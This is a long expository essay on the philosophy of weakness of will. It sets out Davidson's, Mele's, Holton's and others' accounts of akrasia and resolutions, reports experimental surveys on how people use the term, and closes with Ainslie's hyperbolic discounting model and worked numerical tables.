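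Davidson kept both principles because he thought they came from a persuasive picture of acting for a reason. If a man wants to know the time and believes he can find out by looking at his watch, he looks at it. We could write his desire and belief as premises that imply that looking at the watch is desirable. Aristotle treated drawing such a conclusion as the same thing as acting on it, so on his view no one could reach the conclusion and then do something else.

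Davidson noticed that this picture fails even when nobody is weak-willed. Smoking would relax the smoker, which suggests that smoking is better, but it would harm his lungs, which suggests that not smoking is better. If each reason were enough to prove its conclusion, he would have to believe that each option is better than the other. He would face the same contradiction if he resisted the cigarette, and so would anyone with reasons on both sides of a question.

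### The gap between the reasons and the verdict

Davidson compared reasons for acting with evidence about the weather. Suppose a falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes dry weather almost certain. A forecaster who sees both on the same evening cannot conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. She can say only that the barometer is evidence for rain and the red sky is evidence against it.

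He proposed that judgments about reasons also have this form, and wrote them as pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*). Here "pf" stands for *prima facie*, Latin for "at first sight", and the formula means that the consideration *r* counts in favour of *a* over *b*. Let *a* be leaving the cigarette and *b* smoking it. The smoker might then judge as follows.

1. pf(*b* is better than *a*, smoking would relax me)
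2. pf(*a* is better than *b*, smoking damages my lungs)
3. pf(*a* is better than *b*, *e*), where *e* is everything he takes to be relevant
4. *b* is better than *a*

The first two judgments are compatible, since each concerns only what one consideration supports. The third is his *all-things-considered judgment*. Although it covers the relaxation, the lungs and everything else he thinks matters, it is still a judgment about what a set of considerations supports. Davidson admitted that we know of no formula for deriving it from the separate reasons. The fourth, that one option is better, is *unconditional* because it isn't relative to any reasons. Davidson thought that intentional action depends directly on unconditional judgments, so P1 and P2 apply only to them.

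The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the gap between the last two kinds of judgment with the detective Hercule Poirot. Poirot may recognise that all the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty, perhaps because he wants more evidence. Similarly, the smoker can recognise that his reasons, taken together, favour leaving the cigarette without judging unconditionally that leaving it is better. According to Sergio Tenenbaum's *Akrasia and Irrationality*, Davidson's incontinent agent also judges unconditionally in favour of what he does. The smoker therefore makes both the third and fourth judgments. The third is enough to make his act incontinent under Davidson's definition. P1 and P2 remain true because he has no unconditional judgment in favour of leaving the cigarette.

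"All things considered" here means everything the smoker himself knows, believes and cares about. If it meant every relevant truth, the third judgment would entail that leaving the cigarette is better, and he would be making a simple logical mistake.

Davidson argued that someone can think everything he cares about favours an option and still not judge that option better, because a thought can cause a judgment without being the person's reason for it. Suppose that thinking about lung cancer makes the smoker so anxious that having a cigarette seems best to him. The thought has then helped to cause a judgment in favour of smoking, although he regards the risk of cancer as a reason not to smoke.

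So the smoker has not contradicted himself, but Davidson thought he was irrational because he breaks the *principle of continence*, which is to "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". Davidson modelled this on the principle of giving credence to the hypothesis that all the available relevant evidence supports. Logic does not require anyone to follow either principle, but a rational person accepts both. The smoker has a reason for smoking, since it relaxes him, but he has no reason for letting it prevail over a larger set of reasons that already includes it. Davidson concluded that such a person cannot fully understand himself, and finds something "essentially surd", or beyond rational explanation, in his own behaviour.

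### Sam's bottle of wine

Michael Bratman objected in 1979 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Sam is depressed and far into a bottle of wine, although he has to get up early the next day with a clear head. A friend says that Sam's reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger than those for drinking, and asks how he can have thought it best to drink. Sam answers that he is not stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking.

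Davidson has to say that Sam is wrong about his own judgment. Sam is drinking intentionally, and we can suppose that he believes he could stop. If he judged unconditionally that stopping was better, then by P2 he would want to stop more than he wanted to go on, and by P1 he would not intentionally go on. So he can judge only that his reasons, taken together, favour stopping. But unlike Poirot, who is waiting for more evidence, Sam seems to have settled what would be best. On Tenenbaum's reading of Davidson, Sam also judges unconditionally that drinking is better, even though he has just called it stupid.

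Davidson might reply that when Sam says it would be best to abstain, he reports only what his reasons support, and that his drinking reveals his unconditional judgment. But then nothing Sam could say would count as evidence that he had judged unconditionally in favour of abstaining. Even if he said "better, full stop", Davidson would have to take him to be reporting what his reasons support. If only the act can show what the unconditional judgment is, it is hard to see how that judgment differs from an intention. This would explain how someone can intend to do what he thinks his reasons oppose, which is worth explaining, but it would not show that Sam is mistaken about what he judges best.

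According to *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014), Bratman himself held that every action rests on a judgment that one has some reason to do it, but not necessarily most reason. Sam might judge only that the wine will make him feel better for an hour, and drink it for that reason.

One can also weaken P2 without giving up the link between judgment and motivation altogether. *Self-control and Akrasia* describes Michael Smith's proposal that a person who judges that she has to do something will either be motivated to do it or be practically irrational. On this principle, Sam can mean what he says, and his mistake is a failure of rationality. The principle also preserves the contrast Hare wanted between judging an act best and judging a stone roundest, since picking up some other stone is not irrational. It leaves open how someone's motivation comes to depart from his judgment.

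### Desires out of proportion

Alfred Mele has worked on that question since the 1980s. He thinks the strength of a desire can differ from how highly the person rates its object, so he does not accept P2. *Backsliding* (2012) concentrates on what Mele calls core weak-willed actions. Mathien's (2015) review of the book describes these as free, intentional actions by sane people who are not depressed and who are aware, as they act, that they are going against a better judgment they reached by practical reasoning. Sam's depression would exclude him, but the objection to Davidson would hold equally well if Sam were not depressed.

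Neil Levy discusses Mele's example of Jack in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Jack judges that he ought to stay at home and study, having taken into account that tonight's party will be fun. He then goes to the party because he expects it to be fun. He has learned nothing new and has not changed his mind, so the expected fun has somehow motivated him more strongly than the weight he gave it in his judgment would suggest.

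On Mele's account, people who judge an act best normally come to intend it by default, without special effort. Their judgments depend partly on how they evaluate the things they desire. But a desire can be stronger than that evaluation warrants and, if strong enough, can block the default process and produce an intention to do something else.

One cause of the mismatch is nearness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele argued in 1987 that a reward that seems close can move a person out of proportion to the value he places on it when he reflects. Socrates thought nearness distorted what the person believed, but on Mele's account a smoker can want a cigarette more when it is within reach even though his judgment stays the same.

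Mele also points to differences in how people represent what they want. According to Levy, Mele holds that better judgments are more sensitive to the information in a representation than to its power to motivate. For example, the thought "cigarettes are relaxing" and the smell of smoke from the next balcony may give a smoker much the same information. He has already counted the relaxation in deciding that he should not smoke, so the smell gives him no new reason, but it may greatly strengthen his desire. Vivid images also motivate more strongly than dry facts, and attention can increase the difference. A smoker who keeps looking at the packet gives the image more time to strengthen his desire, while he knows the risk of cancer only as a fact.

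Self-control can work on the same causes. The smoker might put the packet in a drawer, think about his cough in the mornings, or go inside and start a conversation. Mathien describes such methods as techniques that people can get better at by practising, although they sometimes fail even for people who are skilled at them.

This raises the question of why someone who wants to smoke more than he wants to refrain would ever use a technique that will stop him smoking. Part of the answer may be that looking away from the packet is a small act. A smoker who could not bring himself to give up the cigarette might still be willing to look away for a moment, and after a minute he may find it easier to do without.

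Mele also answers the sceptic who says that nobody acts freely against his better judgment. One sceptical argument starts from the premise that judging an act best is enough for intending to do it. If someone then doesn't do it, he must have been unable to, so he was compelled to do what he did instead. Mele challenges the premise on the ground that some people with addictions seem to judge that they ought not to take a drug and yet intentionally take it. The final step, from inability to compulsion, is also doubtful. Even if a diner were unable to order the salad she judged best, she might have ten other dishes to choose from, so that inability would not compel her to order the one she chose.

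### Ordinary or compelled?

If strong desires can move people against their judgment, it is harder to see why such acts are free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who is horrified at the idea of doing something but finds herself doing it, because her motivation is so far out of line with her assessment. She seems to be at the mercy of an alien force. Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, says that accounts that separate what people want from what they judge good have trouble distinguishing akrasia from compulsion. Watson had earlier used this difficulty to argue against free akrasia.

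Mele answers that the weak-willed person could have used self-control. This is plausible for a smoker who could easily have put the packet away and did not bother. Mathien asks about harder cases, in which the desire also overwhelms the person's judgment that he should use a self-control technique, or in which he sincerely tries one and fails. Perhaps he could have used a further technique to get himself to use the first, but the same question arises about that one. Levy adds that Mele does not seem to believe that self-control would have succeeded in every case he counts as weakness of will. Philosophers will disagree about whether to call an action free when self-control would have failed.

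The opposite worry is that Mele makes akrasia too ordinary. If judgment is only one of many influences on motivation, acting against it might seem no stranger than choosing the mousse while thinking the cereal healthier. The default route from judgment to intention partly answers this worry by explaining why we are surprised when someone departs from it. But it is not always irrational to depart from what normally happens, so a defender of Mele also needs a requirement such as Smith's, that a person's motivation ought to follow his judgment, and an explanation of why people are subject to it.

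Levy raises a further difficulty. Jack's judgment has no effect on what he does when he goes to the party, but he does not feel dragged there, and going does not seem alien to him. Since the judgment is Jack's own, Levy thinks Mele has to explain how it can be passive while Jack is not. Levy suspects that people in Jack's position make two judgments. They still judge that they have decisive reason not to act as they do, but they also tell themselves that it will be all right just this once. Having given himself this permission would explain why Jack doesn't feel alienated from his act.

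This resembles Davidson's account, except that the two judgments in Levy's account contradict each other. Levy's account probably describes many evenings on the balcony. He says the empirical evidence supports it but is not conclusive, and he admits that he can tell a coherent story of either kind about Mele's examples. Sam remains a problem for Levy's account because he refuses to give himself permission and drinks anyway.

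### Keeping judgment and will together

Sarah Buss argues for a closer link from preferences. As *Self-control and Akrasia* reports her view, nobody can make a person intend to do one thing while she prefers another, and a threat works only by changing her preference. If preferring an act is the same as judging it better, a person who acts against her better judgment does not act both freely and intentionally. But judging an option better might instead be judging that it would be fitting to prefer it, and people do not always have the preferences they think fitting. Sam could then prefer the wine while thinking that he ought to prefer an early night.

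Tenenbaum also tries to keep wanting connected to judging. He defends the *guise of the good*, the view that all intentional action aims at something good. This resembles P2 but need not be as strong. *Self-control and Akrasia* includes him among philosophers who think of desires as perceptions of the good. On this view, a cigarette can look good to a smoker even while he judges that he should not smoke it. If he smokes it, he acts for something that appears good to him, without having to judge that smoking is best.

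Tenenbaum asks whether people who seem akratic really hold the judgment they appear to act against. Their judgment may have shifted as they acted and shifted back afterwards, so he asks why their words should be better evidence than their acts. He replies with the example of a divorce lawyer whose famous client has told her some risqué stories. The lawyer knows that repeating them would endanger her career and be unfair to her client, and she has kept quiet on many occasions. At a party where everyone is gossiping, she tells one of the stories and immediately thinks she has done something tremendously stupid.

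If the lawyer changed her mind, she dropped a stable, well-grounded judgment for reasons she could easily see were bad, then took it up again a moment later, with no new evidence either time. That would be at least as irrational as acting against the judgment, so Tenenbaum thinks the simpler explanation is that she held it throughout. Because the argument works best when the judgment was steady and well founded, Tenenbaum suspects that the older tradition, which defined akrasia as acting against knowledge, may have been right. The argument is weaker for a smoker who has wavered about quitting for twenty years. It is also weaker if, as Levy thinks, temptation regularly leads people to make excuses for themselves, since brief, irrational changes of mind would then be common enough to be a plausible explanation.

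Tenenbaum and Joseph Raz also claim that the guise of the good has an advantage in explaining what reasoning about action has in common with reasoning about belief. Baker argues in *Akrasia and the Problem of the Unity of Reason* that a link between action and the good strong enough to secure this advantage leaves no room for weakness of will, and that they lose the advantage if they weaken the link to make room.

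Schapiro (2021), in *Feeling Like It*, turns from what the weak person judges to how he relates to his own inclination. She examines the "moment of drama", when someone feels like doing something but has not yet decided what to do. People are passive towards their inclinations because they do not choose them. But to have an inclination is already to be motivated, and to be motivated is to be active, so she asks how anyone can be passive towards his own activity. She answers with an "inner animal" view of inclination, on which something in the smoker is already active when he feels like having a cigarette, and he still has to decide whether to go along with it.

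Applied to weakness of will, this suggests that the weak person gives up deciding, whereas Davidson's incontinent agent decides badly. The smoker stops exercising his capacity to decide and lets the inclination to smoke carry on. He does not weigh the cigarette against his health and get the wrong answer, or form a last-minute judgment in favour of smoking. This would explain why Sam can say without confusion that it would be best to abstain, since he still holds that judgment but no longer uses it to settle what to do.

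It is unclear whether giving up deciding is something the smoker does or something that happens to him. If he decides to stop deciding, he has made a decision against his better judgment, which is what the account was supposed to explain. If giving up simply happens to him, he seems compelled. Perhaps he stops without deciding to, as someone can let a conversation lapse without resolving to end it, and is responsible because he could have continued. But he must still find his lighter, step outside so as not to wake the children, and choose the chair out of the wind. Anyone who explains weakness in this way has to say how he can do all of this intelligently and on purpose without having decided whether to smoke.

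## Holton on weakness of will as giving up a resolution

For Davidson, Mele and Schapiro, weakness of will occurs at the time of action, when someone does one thing while judging another better. Richard Holton argued in a 1999 article, and again in his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), that this is akrasia, and that weakness of will is a different failing, giving up a resolution too readily.

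### Each failing without the other

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. This makes him akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time to a rare steak, we would also call him weak-willed. But suppose he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent, and says he has never intended to give up meat and never will. Holton finds this odd and even blameworthy, but he doesn't think it is what we ordinarily mean by weakness of will.

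On Holton's account, the smoker on the balcony can be weak-willed without being akratic. If the craving leads him to reconsider, and he sincerely concludes that this cigarette is worth having, he is not akratic when he lights it. Holton still counts him as weak-willed because he gave up his resolution in response to the very craving he expected when he made it.

People can give up an intention, or even a resolution, without being weak-willed in this sense. Someone who planned to eat at one restaurant and then fancies another may be fickle, but she did not form her plan to resist that fancy. Or suppose a woman resolves to run at six every morning because she knows she will want to stay in bed, but stops when she tears a ligament. Her reluctance to get up, which the resolution was meant to overcome, is not why she stopped. Holton credits Alison McIntyre with showing him that, for weakness of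 will, the desire that defeats a resolution must be of the kind the person formed it to defeat.

Holton adds that someone who unreasonably thinks the reasons for a resolution no longer apply may still not be weak-willed, provided the thought is not a rationalisation prompted by temptation. If the runner decides on a cold morning that her slightly stiff knee is an injury, whether she is weak-willed depends on whether the temptation to stay in bed led her to think so.

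Holton's definition also requires that the revision be unreasonable. Dodd (2007), in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, points out that calling someone weak-willed therefore implies that he should have stuck to his intention, whereas on the traditional view it only describes how his action relates to his judgment. Two friends of the smoker could agree about everything he thought, felt and did, yet disagree about whether he was weak-willed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify weakness of will from psychological facts alone. But without the requirement, people would count as weak-willed whenever a desire they had resolved to resist led them to drop a foolish resolution.

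Ferrero (2012), in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, accepts that there are two failings but doubts that resolutions are as special as Holton suggests. People who make plans normally expect some inclination to do otherwise, so most intentions may be resolutions to some degree. Ferrero also thinks people may use "weakness of will" for other failures to carry out an intention, such as losing one's nerve or getting distracted.

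### How temptation changes a judgment

Holton claims that temptation usually works by corrupting a person's judgment rather than by overpowering it. He cites experiments that Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller published in 1983, in which children could ring a bell to get a sweet at once or wait for a better reward. Holton takes them to show that thinking about the benefits of holding out tends to make people more likely to give in, because they judge those benefits less valuable when tempted. He adds that this happens only when the two rewards are roughly comparable. When people think the reward for waiting is much larger, concentrating on it seems to strengthen their resolve.

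Thinking about his health may help the smoker if he compares a cigarette with twenty years of better health. But if he compares the cigarette with one more evening without smoking, the two may seem close enough for his judgment to shift.

Holton explains the shift by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. A child's attention fixes on the available sweet, and she feels a strong urge to ring the bell and notices that she is likely to give in. Expecting to do what she thinks is worse makes her uncomfortable, so she comes to think it is better. Ferrero points out that Karniol and Miller's experiments support only the claim that judgments shift, and that the explanation is Holton's own. He asks why the child should change her evaluation rather than her prediction that she will give in, and suggests that the pull on her attention might change her evaluation directly.

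Holton makes an exception for addiction, where he thinks desire typically moves the person to act against their judgment without changing it. Ferrero notices a problem with this. Holton holds that people resist both ordinary and addictive temptation by refusing to reconsider. But if an addicted smoker's judgment is not going to shift, it is unclear how refusing to reconsider would protect him.

### Refusing to reopen the question

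If temptation corrupts judgment, a person cannot rely on her judgment to help her resist while she is tempted. Holton therefore thinks she does better not to reconsider her resolution. In his book he treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke and also intends not to let anything deflect him from that intention.

Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from *rehearsing* it. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while thinking again about what to do. Rehearsing it means reminding oneself of it, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without suspending it. Holton compares suspending a resolution to unbolting a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water, which may then be impossible to hold back. But the smoker cannot entirely avoid thinking about cigarettes, because lighting up is automatic for him and he has to watch what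 his hands are doing.

Holton argues that people can refuse to reconsider a resolution, even though trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it back, because reconsidering takes several steps. If someone asks you not to think of the number two, you will fail, but you can easily comply with a request not to work out a long multiplication, unless you are exceptionally good at mental arithmetic. Likewise, the smoker may be unable to keep out the thought of a cigarette but able to stop himself from going through the arguments for having one. Holton finds similar advice in Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who did not blame people for having evil thoughts but warned against dwelling on them. Holton calls the effortful refusal to reconsider *willpower* and thinks it tires with use, as a muscle does.

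Holton finds some support in Walter Mischel's studies of young children, who could ring a bell and have one cookie or wait for an adult to return and have two. Children who could see the two cookies did far worse than those who could not, although Mischel had expected that seeing the reward would help them wait. Children who could see the single cookie also did far worse. The successful ones occasionally murmured that they were waiting for two cookies, but mostly they covered their eyes, sang or made up games with their hands and feet, and one took a nap. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies led children to reconsider. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that looking at a cookie makes a child want it more. The same results would follow from Mele's account of attention, without any appeal to resolutions.

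Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, finds a gap between Holton's account of temptation and his account of resistance. In Holton's description of the children, attention leads to an urge, the urge to a prediction, and the prediction to a new judgment. The children never reconsider what to do, so it is hard to see how refusing to reconsider could help them. Ferrero suggests that Holton may have meant to describe what happens after people have started reconsidering. But then Holton still has to explain what makes them start.

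### Why would a second intention resist any better?

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, considers someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts and then sees one. Liberman asks why temptation should defeat this person's intention not to eat doughnuts but leave intact her intention not to reconsider. The argument relies on a principle about means and ends. If it seems to a rational person that there is a reason to do something, and only one rationally acceptable way to do it, it will seem to her that there is an equally strong reason to do it that way.

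1. The temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. She can make sense of breaking her resolution only if she does so on purpose, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She cannot rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so she seems to have a reason to abandon her intention not to.
4. She cannot rationally abandon that intention without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider it.
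5. She cannot rationally reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to abandon that second intention as well.

Liberman thinks that Holton needs something like the first four steps to explain why temptation threatens an intention at all. The fifth step uses the same kind of reasoning. She claims only that the second intention is no harder to dislodge than the first, not that people never keep their resolutions. She argues that appealing to willpower does not help, because we have no reason to expect people to have more of it for the second intention than the first.

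The argument shows that adding an intention does not by itself add strength, but it may not refute the idea that people resist by not reconsidering. A person who seems to have a reason to reconsider has not yet reconsidered, just as a person who sees two large numbers has not yet multiplied them. If Holton is right that people can stop partway, the smoker resists through a skill in stopping, and the second intention specifies when to use it. Holton would then need to explain that skill, and Ferrero complains that Holton's account of willpower omits many such details.

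Liberman proposes that a resolution is an intention combined with a *desire* not to reconsider it. Doing what one intends not to do is irrational, but doing what one desires not to do, such as filing a tax return, often isn't, so the fifth step fails for desires. She thinks the desire can survive temptation because it has its own source in the person's wish to be someone who carries out her plans.

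Bruxvoort replies that temptation could weaken this desire too. Being effective does not require keeping every resolution, so a person who badly wants to join her friends at a restaurant can decide that one lapse will not matter. Bruxvoort thinks wanting the goal itself helps more. Someone who enjoys running is more likely to finish a marathon than someone who signed up on a dare, whatever either feels about keeping resolutions.

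### When is it reasonable not to reconsider?

Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who has good reason to give up soon. Her first cigarette today would do her little harm and would help her start the day well. Smoking it is reasonable if she has resolved to stop next week, but not if she has resolved to stop today. Since only the resolution differs, she seems to have created a reason not to smoke simply by deciding not to. Michael Bratman called this *bootstrapping* and objected that nobody can acquire a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

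Holton replies that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, which is different from a reason not to smoke. If she reconsiders, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably decide to have the cigarette. Her refusal to reconsider is rational if it comes from a rational habit, and the habit is rational if people who have it do better at achieving their long-term goals. Holton concedes that he has not investigated whether they do. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a rational capacity in its own right and explain its importance without appealing to its consequences.

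A habit of not reconsidering will also protect foolish resolutions. Holton imagines resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it is like, and finding after one day that the thirst is enormous. He thinks anyone who persisted would be stubborn, and that it is reasonable to reconsider in unusual cases like this, where the resolution was trivial and the desire is strong and justified. But a person can hardly find out that his resolution was trivial without thinking about its merits, which is what the habit is supposed to prevent. Holton says the habit has to work without reflection, because anyone deciding whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. A sensible habit would therefore have to give way automatically to certain signs, such as severe thirst or an injury.

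It is hard to say which signs should count. Ginet, in another review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, thinks it reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering unless one learns something new and relevant. The thirsty person has learned that going without water is much worse than he expected, but a smoker in his first week without cigarettes can say the same about his craving. If we think only the thirsty person should reconsider, this is probably because we think stopping smoking is worth the discomfort and going without water is not. We would then be relying on our own view of the two resolutions, as Dodd's point would lead us to expect.

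Ginet also explains why someone can reasonably hope not to reconsider. When the smoker makes his resolution, he thinks that changing his mind after dinner would be a mistake. Ginet contrasts this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which you will receive a huge reward on Tuesday if, on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By Wednesday you will have the money and no reason to drink. You can see this on Monday, so you already think that changing your mind would be correct, and you have no reason to hope that you won't.

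Holton's defence of not reconsidering does not apply once the smoker has reconsidered and come to favour the cigarette. If he still keeps his resolution, he acts against his present better judgment. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, examines whether someone can show strength of will in this way. Ferrero thinks this was the situation that interested Bratman, who asked whether a resolution still counts for anything after the question has been reopened.

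### Is it worse to make excuses?

Suppose two smokers break the same resolution to quit. One lights up while admitting that he shouldn't. The other persuades himself that this is the wrong week to stop because work is busy. Both are weak-willed by Holton's definition, but only the first is akratic. Philosophers have often thought akrasia the clearest case of practical irrationality, because the akratic person acts against his own judgment.

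McIntyre argued in 2006 that weakness of will may be better when it is akratic than when the person rationalises it. The smoker who admits his failure still has the judgment that led him to make the resolution, and he can act on it tomorrow. The smoker who rationalises has reasoned badly as well as broken his resolution, and because he now approves of what he is doing, he has less reason to try again. Aristotle thought, for similar reasons, that the incontinent person is easier to help than the self-indulgent one.

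This does not make the akratic smoker rational. According to Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, McIntyre implicitly criticised her own earlier work in 2006 for equating what is rational with what a person has most reason to do. Her earlier work had left out procedural rationality, which concerns how people form their judgments and whether they follow them. The akratic smoker fails to follow his judgment, while the smoker who changed his mind lets his craving form it. The comparison also assumes that the judgment behind the resolution was sound. If it was not, the smoker who changed his mind may have reached a better view, even if for poor reasons.

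### What people call weakness of will

Holton originally claimed that his account captured the everyday notion of weakness of will and that the traditional account did not. Alfred Mele tested this claim in 2010 by asking students what "weakness of will" meant to them. Eleven, or about 15 per cent, mentioned doing something one believed or knew one should not do, and only one student mentioned going against a decision, intention or resolution. When Mele offered a choice of descriptions, 49 per cent preferred the one about belief or knowledge, 33 per cent preferred the one about decisions or intentions, and 18 per cent thought neither was more accurate.

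Mele also described Joe, who has smoked for forty years. On New Year's Eve, Joe judges that it would be best to smoke his last cigarette that night, but he never decides to stop, and he lights up minutes after waking the next day. Eighty per cent of participants agreed that Joe "displays some weakness of will". When Mele reworded the statement to say that Joe did *not* display any, only 58 per cent disagreed. Holton and May found this discrepancy worrying. They also thought that some participants might have assumed that Joe had resolved to make a decision, and that agreeing he showed "some" weakness committed participants to very little.

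They ran their own experiments, in which participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one experiment, 97 people each read one of four stories.

- Newman, two weeks into a diet, eats doughnuts against both his judgment and his plan.
- Christabel, a Victorian wife, has an affair that she has planned but thinks is not the best option.
- Rocky decides to play football despite a promise to his mother, then stays away because he is afraid, although he also thinks it best not to play.
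- Kima seduces a colleague, as she thinks best and has planned.

A second experiment, with 274 students, used four versions of one story. Carl wants to try skydiving but judges it best not to, on his doctor's advice. The versions differ in whether he resolves to jump and whether he jumps. The table shows how strongly students agreed, on average, that Carl displayed weakness of will.

| What the person went against | Four different stories | Skydiving story |
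|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgment only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Going against a judgment and going against a resolution each raised ratings of weakness of will in both experiments. This counts against Holton's original claim that only resolutions matter. Holton and May take Mele to hold that either one is enough for weakness of will. They argue that Christabel and Rocky should then have scored nearly as high as Newman. They propose instead that each counts towards weakness of will but is not sufficient for it.

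They describe participants as neutral about the two middle cases, but the average responses were neutral because participants were divided. Half agreed that Christabel was weak-willed and a third disagreed. Half also agreed that Rocky was weak-willed, and 27 per cent disagreed. Some people may use the phrase for one failing and some for the other.

Holton and May suspected that the skydiving ratings were lower because jumping out of a plane is not morally bad. To test this, they gave 117 students stories about Phil, who resolves to stay at home and read but goes out with his friends, although he thinks it would be better to stay in. Phil planned to read either French classics or Nazi texts, and his friends planned either to watch a film or to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children. Ratings were higher for the fights than for the film, at 5.73 against 5.23 when Phil had planned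 to read French classics and 5.52 against 4.89 when he had planned to read Nazi texts. His choice of reading made no significant difference.

Moral disapproval therefore seems to affect what people call weak-willed, but it explains only part of the low skydiving ratings. It added about half a point, but Phil's rating for skipping French homework to watch a film (5.23) was more than a point higher than Carl's for jumping against both his judgment and his resolution (4.01). Some participants may have been reluctant to call a parachute jump weak.

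Beebe (2013), in *Weakness of will, reasonability, and compulsion*, interprets earlier surveys as showing that broken resolutions and moral evaluations matter as much to people as akrasia does. Beebe's four experiments examined hasty changes of mind, the reasonableness of what the person had resolved to do, and whether people call someone who acts from compulsion or addiction weak-willed.

Holton gave up his claim about the everyday notion, and the joint paper remarks that he "should have known better" than to make it without evidence. His distinction between the two failings does not depend on which of them people call weakness of will.

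## Ainslie on discounting, reversals and bargaining with future selves

Holton describes how a smoker might protect a resolution once he is tempted. He says less about why a smoker who wants to quit in the morning wants a cigarette that night, even though he has learned nothing new about smoking. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist whose early experiments were on pigeons, attributes such changes to the way animals and people value delayed rewards. He uses the same idea to explain how people resist temptation. In his view, people treat what they do today as a sign of what they will do later, so a smoker's choice about one cigarette also affects whether he expects to resist later ones.

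### Three discounting formulas

To *discount* a reward is to value it less because it will come later. In the formulas below, A is the reward's value if it comes immediately, and D is the delay in days.

- *Exponential discounting*: value = A × δ^D, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each day of delay removes the same proportion of whatever value is left.
- *Hyperbolic discounting*: value = A / (1 + kD), where k measures impatience. The first days of delay remove a large proportion of the value, and later days remove less and less.
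- *β–δ discounting*, also called quasi-hyperbolic: value = A if the reward comes at once, and A × β × δ^D if it comes later. When β is below 1, everything that is not immediate loses a fixed proportion of its value, in addition to ordinary exponential discounting.

Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential model of discounting in 1937. *Temptation* (2024) credits David Laibson with adding the parameter β to it in 1997 to capture a preference for immediate rewards. Ainslie proposed in 1975 that animals and people discount hyperbolically, and Mazur supplied the hyperbolic formula with the parameter k in 1987.

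Suppose someone can have either 50 units of something or 100 units ten days after that. An exponential discounter may be very impatient, but she never changes her mind merely because time has passed. As both rewards come a day closer, their values grow by the same proportion, so the 100 is always worth 2 × δ^10 times as much as the 50, where δ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps for each day of delay. If she prefers the 100 a month ahead, she still prefers it when she could have the 50 at once. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* cite a 1956 result by Strotz that no other formula has this property, provided that discounting depends only on how far away a reward is from the present.

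Now suppose that she discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.2 a day.

| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 29.4 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

She prefers the 100 until the 50 is five days away, and then she switches to the 50. Both values rise as the days pass, but the value of the 50 rises faster at the end, because under this formula cutting a delay from two days to none makes a much larger difference than cutting one from twelve days to ten.

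A β–δ discounter can switch too, but only on the day the 50 becomes available. If β is 0.4 and δ is 1, she values the 50 at 20 and the 100 at 40 on every earlier day. On the day itself, β no longer applies to the 50, so she values it at its full 50 and the 100 still at 40.

Exponential discounting also fits poorly with how people treat the distant future. The lecture slides suggest that many people prefer gratification today to gratification tomorrow by at least 1 per cent. At that rate, an exponential discounter would value a reward a year away at less than 3 per cent of its full worth, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.01 would value it at more than a fifth. Ainslie (2021) points out in *Willpower with and without effort* that people do invest in remote goals, such as security in old age and the welfare of their grandchildren.

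In Ainslie's model, options compete as in a market, and the one with the highest present value wins. A person who takes the 50 therefore does what she most wants to do at that moment. The formulas don't show whether her judgment has shifted too or she still judges the 100 better. In the second case, she may be akratic in the way Mele describes, with a desire out of proportion to her evaluation.

### Reversals in the laboratory

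Chung and Herrnstein found in 1967 that when pigeons chose between two sources of food, they divided their responses in proportion to how soon each source delivered it. Ainslie noticed that if a reward's pull is inversely proportional to its delay, a pigeon should prefer a large, late reward when both rewards are far off, but switch to a small, early one when it is close. He thought the pigeon might then have an incentive to commit itself in advance to the larger reward. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ainslie's 1974 experiment confirmed this. While both rewards were some way off, pigeons were more likely to choose the larger one if doing so removed the chance to take the smaller one later.

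Pigeons presumably make no judgments about what is best, yet their preferences reverse, so a reversal in a person is not by itself evidence of akrasia.

Researchers have since fitted hyperbolic curves to the choices of several species, including humans. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes the fit to choices between delayed rewards as consistently excellent. The evidence on adults is more mixed. Ainslie acknowledges that when researchers examined each adult's financial choices separately, exponential curves fitted better for about half of the adults. He thinks these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and have learned to compensate. His evidence is that animals and children discount hyperbolically, and that the curves become less steep as people mature. But a hyperbolic curve can become less steep without becoming exponential, so the change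 in steepness does not show that adults who discount exponentially once discounted differently.

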